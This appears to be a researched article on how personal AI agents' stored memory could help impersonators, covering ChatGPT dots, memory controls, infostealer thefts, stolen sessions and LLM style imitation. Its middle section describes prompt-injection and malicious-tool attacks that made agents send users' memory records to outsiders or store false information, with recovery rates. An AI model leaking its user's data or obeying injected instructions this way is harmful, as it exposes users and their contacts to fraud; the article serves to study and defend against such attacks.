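# Personal AI agents and impersonation: what an agent's knowledge of its user is worth to an attacker

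## What a personal agent stores about its user and how an impersonator could use it

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user across services such as mail, messages and calendar, and that remembers the user and its own earlier findings between sessions. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for a question, it can open the user's accounts and start work unprompted. OpenAI's "dots" are a current example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* introduce them on 29 September 2026 as always-on agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots began on the more expensive plans. Since 2 December they have come with ChatGPT Plus worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one use OpenAI describes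 there, a dot notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do that, the dot must have kept a record of the purchase or be able to find one.

Agent memory is what the agent keeps about its user after a session ends, whether as verbatim records, summaries or inferred facts. Over months it can form a behavioural fingerprint, the combination of writing style, routines and relationships that distinguishes one person from others.

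Social engineering means deceiving people into acting against their interests, rather than breaking software. The most familiar form is phishing, a deceptive message that asks the recipient to open a link, give up a password or send money. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing adapts the message to its recipient, usually with a pretext, an invented situation that gives the recipient a reason to believe it. Most people ignore a stranger's request for payment, but the request is harder to ignore if it mentions the roofer who actually came on Monday. An attacker has to research the recipient to write such a message, and an agent's memory already holds much of the necessary information in up-to-date form.

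It isn't obvious how much an agent's memory helps an attacker in practice. An attacker can already learn a lot about most people from social media, an employer's website and data from old breaches, and someone who has broken into a mailbox hardly needs a summary of it. The relevant measure is therefore the added risk, which is the harm expected if the attacker has the agent's memory minus the harm expected from what the attacker could get anyway.

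### Two directions of attack

An impersonator with a copy of someone's agent memory can use it to deceive the user's contacts or the user. The impersonator can pose as the user when messaging the contacts. When targeting the user, the impersonator poses as somebody the user has reason to trust, such as a bank, an employer or a relative, and uses knowledge about the user to be convincing.

An attacker needs different material to deceive the user than to impersonate her to someone else, such as her brother. To deceive the user, the attacker mostly needs facts: what she is waiting for, whom she pays, when she is too busy to look closely. Her writing style matters far more when the target is her brother, who has read thousands of her messages and may become suspicious at a wrong greeting before he reaches the content. He can also ask about their shared history. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa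 and colleagues, 2026), people tried to tell someone they knew from an impersonator in a text chat. The paper sorts the clues they used into style, personality traits and biographical facts. An agent with access to years of mail can hold all three.

The separation isn't complete, because a mailbox contains both sides of every correspondence. Someone who steals verbatim records gets the brother's messages as well as the sister's, and could imitate him to deceive her. The target is still the user, but writing style matters in this kind of attack.

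Attackers can now also impersonate the agent itself. Since 28 October, Pro subscribers in the United States have been getting a beta feature that lets a dot text its user over iMessage or RCS (the newer standard for phone messages), sometimes unprompted. OpenAI lets the dot exchange texts only with its user, but this can't stop a stranger from texting the user and claiming to be the dot. A user who is used to helpful unprompted messages may be more likely to believe such a text. That last point is conjecture, but phishing tends to imitate senders people already expect to hear from.

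The two directions also differ in who can control the data. The user chose the agent, can read its settings and can turn its memory off. Her contacts did not choose it and usually have no way of knowing that it reads what they write.

### How a message becomes a memory

Most agents with long-term memory run some version of the same loop, which *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides into retrieval, planning, action and writing.

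The agent first retrieves context for the request. Part of this comes from short-term memory, a window of recent steps in the current session that empties when a new session begins. The rest comes from long-term memory, a database that persists. To search the database, the software represents every stored record as an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same with the request and fetches the k records that lie nearest. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Gao and colleagues use:

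LTM(x) = { d in D : dist(e(x), e(d)) is among the k smallest }

Here x is the current input, D is the database, d is one record in it and e(·) is the embedding. A request about dinner with the user's brother therefore retrieves records about the brother and perhaps about restaurants, but not about the user's taxes.

In the planning stage, the language model receives those records, its instructions and a list of available tools. It produces either a final answer or a tool call, in this case to the calendar. The agent makes the call, the calendar's response becomes the next input, and the loop starts again with a new retrieval. Common agent frameworks set a limit of between 5 and 20 tool calls per request.

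At the end of each round, the agent saves the input and the action it took. It saves them to short-term memory automatically, and it sometimes condenses them before saving them to long-term memory. The input may be a sentence the user typed or something a tool returned, such as the text of an email. In this design, the brother's words can therefore enter the memory of his sister's agent even if she never pasted them into a chat.

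The condensing step has changed most in recent years, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it changed in ChatGPT. Memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue, such as the user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out what to keep without anyone asking. The 2026 version of that process is rebuilt and much more capable. It draws on many conversations at once and picks up implicit as well as explicit preferences. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco will get local suggestions.

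It also rewrites entries as time passes. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. This fixes a nuisance for the user, but it also removes a small accidental protection, because a thief who relies on stolen notes is less likely to make a mistake when the notes are current.

OpenAI's demonstrations show how much such a memory can hold. In them, ChatGPT draws on the make and model of the user's camera, underwater housing and lights; a home near Ladera in Portola Valley, California; an upcoming work trip; a strict need for air conditioning at night; and a dislike of cramped seating when dining alone. These details improve the answers, as OpenAI meant to show, but a stranger who had them would also know where the user lives, when they will be abroad and what expensive equipment they own.

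The form in which an agent stores information matters to an impersonator about as much as its subject. Verbatim messages preserve the writing style of both the user and their contacts. Stated facts, which the user told the agent outright ("I'm vegetarian"), are compact and probably accurate but contain almost none of the user's writing style. Inferred facts are conclusions the system drew from several conversations. They can be wrong, and the user may never have seen them written down, which is why Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* calls this newer kind of record harder to audit.

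With live access, the agent reads the mailbox when a task requires it and need not store anything afterwards. If it keeps nothing, an attacker who copies the agent's memory gets none of the mail, but one who takes control of the agent or its login gets everything in the account, back to the first message. ChatGPT's cloud browser works partly this way. OpenAI states that it does not store the user's passwords, but a session on a website may stay signed in so the user doesn't have to log in again for the next task.

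Many features mix these forms. ChatGPT's Meetings plugin listens to a meeting, writes personalised notes and then deletes the audio, leaving a summary but no verbatim record. This gives decent protection against imitation, since the summary is in the model's wording and reveals little about how anyone in the room talks, but it does much less to hide what they talked about.

### What ChatGPT keeps and what its user can delete

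OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that when Memory is on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. These sources vary by plan and region. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from chat history, but says Memory does not retain every detail of every conversation.

The range of personal data that users could connect to ChatGPT grew quickly in the second half of 2026. According to the release notes, users could link several Google accounts from late August, so one conversation could draw on both private and work mail. Free users in the United States could connect their bank accounts from 2 October, and users on every plan could connect iCloud mail and calendars from 27 October. Subscribers to some paid plans can also have ChatGPT start a task whenever a new Gmail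 message arrives, so someone else can trigger the task by sending them an email.

Default settings vary in how permissive they are. Temporary chats start without personalisation and never create memories unless the user saves them. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, the newer form of memory is off until an administrator makes it available. Connected apps have more permissive defaults. In September OpenAI moved new health-data connections onto the general default for plugins, "Allow low-risk actions". This setting lets ChatGPT use connected data when relevant without asking each time, and requires it to ask only before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of users of the health feature had already chosen to skip the questions. In Enterprise accounts, Dots were off by default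 in September and on by default in December.

Users can check what ChatGPT remembers by opening a memory summary, asking in a chat, or looking at the sources that sometimes appear under an answer, but none of these gives a complete list. OpenAI says the summary is a high-level view that may leave things out, and that the listed sources may not show every factor behind a response.

Deletion is more complicated, because the same fact can be stored in several places and each control covers only some of them. The following table draws on OpenAI's memory page and *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

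| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Most future references to the fact | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | That chat | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | That memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
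| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app | Future access through that account | Past conversations, saved files and memories |

Turning Memory off and later on again can bring back deleted information, since ChatGPT may build new memories from old chats that are still in the history. A user who wants a fact gone has to find every copy, because a thief needs only one. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless asked. This limits what ChatGPT saves as memories but doesn't remove those details from the chats where the user discussed them.

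Like ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude keep memory across conversations, but each has its own settings. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs on the user's machine and keeps its memory there as ordinary text files. The user can open, edit or delete these files, which show what the agent has stored far more clearly than a summary page does. Any other program with access to the folder can also read them, and thieves have already stolen such files.

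Wellyanto and colleagues class OpenClaw as "personalised", meaning a tool fitted to its user, and reserve "personal agent" for a system that replicates the user's voice and reasoning. This is a sensible distinction between purposes, but both kinds of system can use much the same data. They built their imitation of one author from ten years of that author's personal messages, and an assistant with access to a message archive can read the same kind of collection to suggest times for dinner.

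### The Apple Messages plugin

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that gives ChatGPT access to that sort of archive. In the ChatGPT desktop app on Macs with Apple's own chips, it can search and read iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations, and prepare and send messages through Apple's Messages app. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends a message. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that the user can also choose to have messages sent automatically. The plugin is available on every plan, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the parts of the app meant for longer tasks and programming.

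Anthropic offered this before OpenAI did. Its *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) lists an extension, added in March, that lets Claude read and send messages and search the user's contacts on a Mac.

*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists several macOS permissions needed to set up the OpenAI plugin: AppleScript, which lets one program operate another; Accessibility, which lets a program control what is on the screen; and Full Disk Access, which opens files that macOS otherwise keeps from apps. Full Disk Access covers much more than Messages, and the privacy company Proton singled it out as a separate security concern.

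OpenAI stores less than those permissions suggest. The company told Fortune that installing the plugin neither uploads nor indexes the message history, and that ChatGPT reads messages only when the user makes a request that needs them. The desktop app keeps its conversations on the Mac by default. If the user saves a conversation to the cloud, any message content in it, including texts from contacts, is saved too. That content stays there until the user deletes it, and it may inform the memories that OpenAI stores in the cloud. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that OpenAI processes every ChatGPT conversation, wherever the transcript is stored.

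*ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that one use OpenAI suggests is finding birthdays in messages and adding them to the calendar. The task is harmless, but it also copies a friend's personal detail from an encrypted conversation into another database, and the friend has no say in it.

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, called the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and likened it to spyware, because people who write to a plugin user will never learn that a third party can read their messages. Walsh accepts that the encryption remains mathematically intact. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between devices, and the plugin reads it after it arrives. But if another company's servers hold a copy, hackers, insiders or the authorities might look there too. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer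 of the mobile security company Lookout, thought "spyware" was a little too strong for a feature that is off until the user grants access, but he still saw significant risk in opening a channel that people have treated as secure.

Freedom of the Press Foundation is less alarmed. Contacts could always take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider, so anyone writing something private already had to rely on the recipient to respect that privacy. The Foundation argues that AI makes this existing problem worse. Walsh partly answers this by distinguishing someone who takes a screenshot, and so breaks a confidence personally, from the plugin, which lets an outsider into the conversation.

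The difference that matters most for impersonation is probably volume. A screenshot captures one exchange that somebody chose to save, while a searchable archive of several years contains the hundreds of messages needed to reveal a person's writing style and daily routine. By default, however, the plugin mostly provides live access, so a thief who copied the user's cloud memories would get little from it. A thief with full control of the Mac could read the Messages archive with or without ChatGPT. The added risk therefore looks modest as long as the defaults stay in place. It rises if the user saves conversations that use the plugin to the cloud. It rises more sharply with automatic sending, because an attacker who can steer the agent could then write to the user's contacts from the user's real account, and checking the sender's number would not reveal the impersonation.

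None of this helps the contacts protect themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues observe that the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed to the connection. An attack in the user's name would target these same people.

### A fictional user and ten entries from her agent's memory

Dilys Harker is an invented person. She manages a veterinary clinic and has a brother called Owen and a close friend called Bea. For about a year, she has used a personal agent connected to her mail, calendar and messages. Ten entries from its memory might look like this.

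| No. | Entry | Form | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text to Owen, word for word: "running 10 late, dont let him order for me x" | Verbatim | Style |
| 2 | Writes to family in lower case and ends with one "x"; signs work mail "Regards, Dilys" | Inferred | Style |
| 3 | Swims before work on Tuesdays and Thursdays and does not see her phone until about eight | Inferred | Routine |
| 4 | Approves the clinic's supplier payments on Friday afternoons | Stated | Routine |
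| 5 | Splits their mother's care-home fees with Owen, who sends her his half each month | Stated | Relationships, routine |
| 6 | Messages Bea most evenings and calls her "Captain" | Inferred | Relationships, style |
| 7 | Will be in Lisbon from 12 to 19 March; Owen has the spare key | Stated | Routine, relationships |
| 8 | Is waiting for biopsy results and has told only Bea | Inferred | Secrets, relationships |
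| 9 | The alarm code at the clinic, which she asked the agent to keep | Stated | Secrets |
| 10 | Vegetarian; prefers an aisle seat | Stated | None of these |

Entries 4, 5 and 8 would be the most useful in an attack on Dilys, because each gives the attacker a pretext she already expects to hear about. Entry 8 is the worst of them, because someone waiting for a medical result is likely to open a message about it straight away. An attacker could work out part of entry 4 without the agent, since a clinic manager's job title is often public and the attacker could guess that she approves payments, though not that she does it on Fridays.

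An attacker targeting Owen could use entries 1 and 2 to judge how a message from his sister should look, and entry 5 to give him a reason to send money. Entry 3 shows when Dilys wouldn't answer if Owen rang her to check, so a routine that sounds trivial weakens his best defence.

Bea is the only person Dilys has told about the biopsy, so a mention of it works almost like a password between them. An attacker who knew about it could use it to pose as Dilys to Bea, or as Bea to Dilys. The entry would lose much of its value to an attacker if Dilys told her whole family. The nickname in entry 6 could be used in the same way, but less effectively.

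Anyone who has the code in entry 9 can use it without deception. Entry 10 is nearly useless to an impersonator, though providers like to use facts of this kind to explain what memory is for.

The form of the entries also limits how well someone could use them to imitate Dilys. They include only one text message, and entry 2 describes a few of her habits without showing how she jokes, apologises or asks a favour. Her message archive does show this, but it isn't in the table because the agent reads it through live access instead of storing it. Someone who copied the ten entries would have to invent the rest of her voice, while someone who took over the agent could look it up in the archive.

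## How stored data reaches an impersonator

An impersonator needs access to the ten entries about Dilys Harker to use them. The person with access might be a criminal with malware on her laptop, a developer whose tool her agent uses, a lawyer with a subpoena, or somebody who lives with her, and each would get different material. Some could also write to her contacts from her own account, which may be more useful than all ten entries.

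### Malware on the user's device

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, login sessions and files from a computer and sends them to its operator. On 13 February 2026, an infostealer copied files from the folder where someone's OpenClaw agent kept its settings. The date comes from Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*, which cites BleepingComputer and describes the theft as the first of its kind that researchers had documented.

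Hudson Rock, which sells companies intelligence about infostealer infections, found the case. It has not named the victim or explained how the malware got onto the machine. Alon Gal, its chief technology officer, told the cybersecurity site The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that criminals have used since late 2018. The malware searched the disk for sensitive file types and folder names, and ".openclaw" was among the names that matched. It had no module written specifically for OpenClaw.

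| File taken | What Hudson Rock saw | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The victim's email address, the location of the agent's working folder, and a gateway token, which lets a program connect to the agent | A thief could connect to the agent from elsewhere if the machine accepted outside connections, or pose as the victim's own software |
| device.json | The cryptographic keys of the victim's device, including the private one | A thief could sign messages as that device and perhaps open encrypted logs or linked cloud services |
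| soul.md | Instructions to the agent, including one to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising | The agent had wide access to the victim's life |
| AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | That the malware took them | They "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events |

The last row matters most for impersonation, but Hudson Rock published only an inference about it, that an agent instructed to read and organise boldly would have written a lot down. This is plausible, but OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, so the victim had used it for about three months at most. Some people also install an agent and hardly use it. If the instruction came with the software, it would also reveal little about this user.

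Hudson Rock also had its own AI system, Enki, assess the files. Enki's analysis described how a thief could combine the tokens, keys and personal context to reach "a total compromise of the user's digital identity". This is an account of what a thief could do, from a company that profits when customers worry about infostealers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* reported the finding as the researchers' claim.

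Nobody has documented a later impersonation of this victim. *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, mentions that the theft exposed users to impersonation but records no instance of it.

Hudson Rock expected criminals to build modules for agent files, as they already had for Chrome and Telegram. A month later, Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) still described this as a future possibility. In an undated overview of the year's trends, Hudson Rock (2026) then reported a "surge" in infections designed to retrieve OpenClaw files, including memory. It gave no count, and the article ends by inviting readers to schedule a sales demonstration.

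The evidence that criminals now look for AI credentials is firmer. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes an infostealer that the security company Symantec examined in October. Early versions of Aoki targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. The newest also takes login cookies for ChatGPT and the Claude desktop app, and the settings files of several coding assistants. Symantec infers that Aoki's operators want money because it also targets cryptocurrency wallets, and adds that a thief can resell a stolen AI key or run up usage on the victim's account. None of the files on Symantec's published list is a store of personal memories.

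A Russian news report comes closer to the danger Hudson Rock described. Черкесова (2026), in *Вредоносные программы начали составлять досье на пользователей* ("Malware has begun compiling dossiers on users"), writes that in September specialists found apps that could access people's AI chat histories as well as their logins. The malware could work out a victim's profession and interests. If this is right, at least some criminals have begun to treat chat history as information about a person, while others treat it only as part of an account to resell.

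No one knows how often malware steals an agent's memory. Hudson Rock's database covers more than 30 million infected computers, but the company has not said how many of them held an agent's files.

### Stolen accounts

A thief can look in a user's online account for memories saved by ChatGPT or Claude. After a login, the website gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies a valid token may be able to enter the account without the password or second login code.

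Criminals used stolen sessions to get into Claude users' accounts in the summer of 2026. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that Anthropic believes someone picked the sessions out of data that Vidar and other general-purpose infostealers had already collected. The intruders used up the victims' paid allowance. Anthropic signed the stolen sessions out, removed saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorised. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense*, considers free use of Claude the likely motive and mentions social engineering only as a further possibility. The intruders could presumably have read their victims' chats, but the harm reported so far is the lost allowance.

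Okta, a company that sells login security, examined a batch of infostealer data that a criminal vendor gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. About 7% of the machines (404) held session tokens for Anthropic, and 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not expired. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. An unexpired token won't always work, since the provider or an employer may have cancelled the session.

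The same data gives a reason to doubt that the AI account is the most valuable thing an attacker gets. Google tokens were on 4,144 of the machines, about 71%, and more than nine in ten of those tokens were unexpired. Google uses one login for all its services, so a working token may open the user's mailbox. The Claude session would then add whatever the user told Claude but never put in an email. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if Google's general login counts as AI-related.

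Okta's percentages come from one free sample of data on machines that malware had already infected. They don't measure what share of agent users lose an account in a year, and no one has published that figure.

### Malicious tools and hidden instructions

Agents depend on tools that other people write, and some of those tools exist only to deliver malware. Infosecurity Magazine has reported hundreds of malicious cryptocurrency add-ons for OpenClaw. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) adds two Mac infostealers that criminals had disguised as skills, which are packages that teach the agent a new task. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described fake connectors for cryptocurrency exchanges that started an infostealer on Windows before the agent had used them. In all of these cases, criminals use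 the agent's popularity to attract victims, and the theft works like any other malware infection.

A September incident came much closer to agent memory. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers published three altered versions of MemTensor's add-on, which connects OpenClaw to an online memory service. Malware in those versions ran at every memory recall and received the text of the user's request. The attackers were very well placed to collect personal information, yet they had built the malware to look for passwords and keys to developers' cloud and code accounts. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that credentials were still easier to sell than personal information.

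A tool can also get memories out of an agent without infecting the computer. Companies that run agents for many people keep each user's memory separate, under an identifier that no other user can reach, so an attacker who signs up as an ordinary customer can't extract someone else's records. In a July 2026 study, Gao and colleagues instead tested an attacker who develops a tool that the victim's agent uses.

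Separating users' memories does not help here because the victim's own agent reads the data, so no user accesses another's memory. The agent has permission to search its user's memory and often has to pass on some of what it finds. For example, it may send details of a patient's condition to a clinic's system to book an appointment. In the study, a malicious tool induced the agent to send far more than the task needed.

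The researchers filled a test memory with 200 records, mostly using public medical conversations, and connected it to an agent running on GPT-5-mini.

| How often the user's requests involved the tool | Share of records recovered |
|---|---|
| Without limit (200 requests in the test) | 80.0% |
| 20 times | 47.0% |
| 5 times | 25.0% |
| Once, with the conversation continuing | 14.0% |
| Once, followed by 200 everyday requests in new conversations | 76.5% |

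The last row is the most worrying, because a user who tried a bad tool once and never went back to it could still lose three-quarters of the records. In the unlimited test, the agent also answered the user's question properly 61.5% of the time, so many users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The attack recovered records almost exactly from the simplest memory design, so a message stored verbatim would have kept its style. It recovered fewer records (55.0%), and matched them less closely, when the design summarised memories and filtered what it retrieved. The memory was also small, at 200 records. An agent with years of notes would presumably reveal a smaller share in the same number of requests, though not necessarily fewer records.

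On two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, the attack recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the test records, depending on the conditions. Telling the agent not to send out private data cut the 80.0% figure to 32.5%, and having a second model screen the tool's replies cut it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues also point out that a tool that requires users to sign in can reveal whose records they are, which an impersonator needs to know to make much use of them.

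An attacker doesn't need to supply a tool if the agent reads web pages or email. Instructions hidden in that content can redirect the agent, which is known as prompt injection. The developer Ayush Paul demonstrated this with Claude in July 2026. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking conversation in which Claude sent Paul's name, employer and answers to security questions to an outside server. Paul considered Claude's memory system secure on its own and thought the problem came from combining it with web browsing. This fits the findings of Gao and colleagues, since in both cases the agent was allowed to read the memory and the failure came when it passed the contents on.

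Hidden instructions can also add information to an agent's memory. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and the AI assistant is already lying to you"; Antipov, 2026) reports an attack in which even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored false information 49% of the time. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) covers a similar demonstration called GhostWriter. Planting false information could be as useful to an impersonator as stealing data. If someone planted a false phone number for Owen in the memory of Dilys's agent, she might later write to the impostor of her own accord.

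All of these results come from researchers attacking test systems or their own accounts. They show how well such attacks can work, but how often criminals use them against real users is unknown.

### Taking over the agent itself

An attacker who controls the agent may not need to steal any data, because Dilys's agent can already write to Owen from her real address and continue their conversation from yesterday. If Owen checks the sender, he finds his sister's account. The agent can also use her archive to write the message in her style. The attacker can read any reply, since it goes to her account.

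Criminals have hijacked mailboxes for decades, but taking over an agent may give them access to mail, texts and calendar together, and the agent's memory can help them identify the people who matter. *How Digital Assistants Change Social Engineering*, from TrendAI, another security vendor, treats both the assistant's knowledge and its ability to act for its user as things attackers could exploit.

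The gateway token in the February case could have led to a takeover only if the victim's machine accepted connections from outside, and Hudson Rock did not report whether it did. The security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, according to The Hacker News, and some of them might let an outsider run commands. SecurityScorecard said an intruder no longer has to break into several systems: "They need one exposed service that already has authority to act." How many of the exposed installations have actually been taken over is unknown.

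Many agents ask the user to approve a message before it goes out. This is a good defence against hidden instructions, because the real user can refuse. It does much less against someone who has stolen the login and can approve the message as the user. If the agent sends messages automatically, neither attack needs the real user's approval.

### Providers and courts

When a company stores agents' memory on its servers, a break-in could expose many users' data at once, including verbatim chats that the users have forgotten. Stored facts about money and family would then help the thief choose whom to impersonate.

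Courts and police can obtain the same data lawfully. Some government requests are for content, such as the user's prompts and the model's answers, which is the part an impersonator would want. Others are for data such as account information. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It received another 224 requests for other data and disclosed data in 146. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, requests for content rose to 146 and requests for other data to 620. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data.

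These numbers are small for such widely used services, and the police have little reason to pose as Dilys to her brother. A legal order matters mainly because it creates another copy, which investigators, lawyers and perhaps a court then have to keep safe.

Civil cases may carry more risk. OpenAI (2026) explains to lawyers how to serve a civil subpoena for a user's data, and promises to notify the user before disclosure where the law allows. The other side in a lawsuit can be a former spouse or business partner, who already knows the user's contacts and may have a grudge. Impersonation by such a person is conjecture, but they would be better prepared for it than most strangers. The government-request figures don't include civil requests or breaches at providers.

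### People close to the user

A partner or colleague who can unlock the user's device can read the stored data without malware or a court order. Anyone who opens Dilys's laptop can read the memory summary she uses to check what her agent knows. They can also ask the agent directly. Scrolling through a year of messages to find out whom she has been confiding in would take an evening, but asking the agent takes a few seconds.

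A partner would already know much of what they found in the agent's data, such as when Dilys swims and how she signs her texts, and probably has a thousand examples of her writing on their own phone. They would not know about the biopsy, because she has told only Bea. A colleague at the clinic would know less about her private life and so would learn more from the agent, including about the care-home fees and the key that Owen keeps.

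Someone in this position could also write to Bea from Dilys's phone and mention the biopsy. The message would come from the usual device in the usual place, so a provider that watches for suspicious logins would probably notice nothing odd. For the same reason, these cases would not appear in infostealer data or in reports on government requests, so the figures from those sources can't be used to estimate how common they are.

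## Imitating a person's writing style

Someone who writes to Bea from Dilys's phone still has to sound like Dilys, and so does a thief who has copied her agent's memory and writes from an unfamiliar number. A language model can do the writing for either, given some of her messages or a description of how she writes. Researchers have measured how close such imitations come, mostly with software as the judge. Software gives repeatable results, but they don't directly show whether an imitation would deceive a person such as Owen or Bea.

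### How software compares two texts

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style through features such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length. Small words like "of" and "but" are especially useful because people use them whatever the subject and rarely think about them. Forensic linguists use stylometry in criminal cases. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell the two writers apart because they used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

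Authorship verification is a test of whether the same person wrote two texts. Much of the current software begins by turning each text into an embedding, as an agent's memory does. Here, though, developers train the model on texts by known authors, so that two texts by one person end up close together even if one is about a kettle and the other about a hotel. The software then measures the cosine distance between the embeddings:

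d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens. If the distance is below a set threshold, the verdict is "same author", and otherwise it is "different authors".

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compares pairs of Amazon reviews, using a distance of 0.2648 as the threshold that best separated pairs by one reviewer from pairs by two. The mean distance was 0.1967 for same-author pairs and 0.3713 for different-author pairs. Suppose Dilys has reviewed a kettle, and a review of a tent then appears under her name. If the two reviews are 0.1967 apart, the software attributes both to her. If they are 0.3713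 apart, it rejects the tent review. It also rejects the tent review at 0.27, but the evidence is very thin because that distance is only 0.0052 above the threshold.

Given one random pair of reviews by the same author and one by different authors, the software rated the same-author pair as more similar about 96% of the time. That is a good result, but each review was about 700 words long, and some people's reviews still differed enough to look like the work of two authors. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the similarity scores for the two kinds of pairs overlap.

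### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara used this measure to test whether language models can pass for a particular person. From 2,144 people with at least six reviews each, they picked the 100 who wrote most consistently and kept six reviews by each. They split each person's reviews into two sets of three, with about 2,100 words per set, and gave a model one set at a time. The model had to write a new review in the same style about a kind of product that the samples didn't cover, so it couldn't succeed by repeating what the author had said.

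Each model received two kinds of instruction. The simple one, similar to what an unskilled impersonator might write, was to learn the style and write a review. The detailed one also included a list of aspects of style to pay attention to, such as rhythm and vocabulary, and a ban on copying sentences or phrases. The six models produced 2,400 reviews in all. An imitation passed if its distance from the author's samples was below 0.2648.

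| Model | Passed, simple instruction | Passed, detailed instruction | Passed overall | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |

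On average, imitations by five of the six models were further from the target author than a random stranger's review would be, which is a worse result than the pass rates alone suggest. Even Gemini's mean distance, 0.3003, was above the threshold.

The likely reason is that each model has a strong style of its own. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports the same pattern with 50 bloggers and Qwen 3, a mid-sized open model. Software could usually identify which blogger the model was imitating by comparing generated texts with each other, so the imitation did change the writing. But all the generated texts resembled each other far more than they resembled any real blogger's writing.

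The models would probably do worse at imitating most people, who write less consistently than these 100 reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara found that people who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, and the link was clear for every model except DeepSeek. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Dilys writes to her family in lower case and to suppliers in full sentences, so a random sample of her messages would show a model conflicting styles. A thief would find imitating her somewhat easier if her agent had already sorted her habits by recipient, as in entry 2 of its memory.

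### Copied sentences and stored messages

Gemini's lead looks less impressive because it copied about seven whole sentences per author under each kind of instruction, including the one that forbade copying (last column of the table). Some were stock phrases that fit almost any product, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". In other sentences, it kept the author's wording and changed the brand name.

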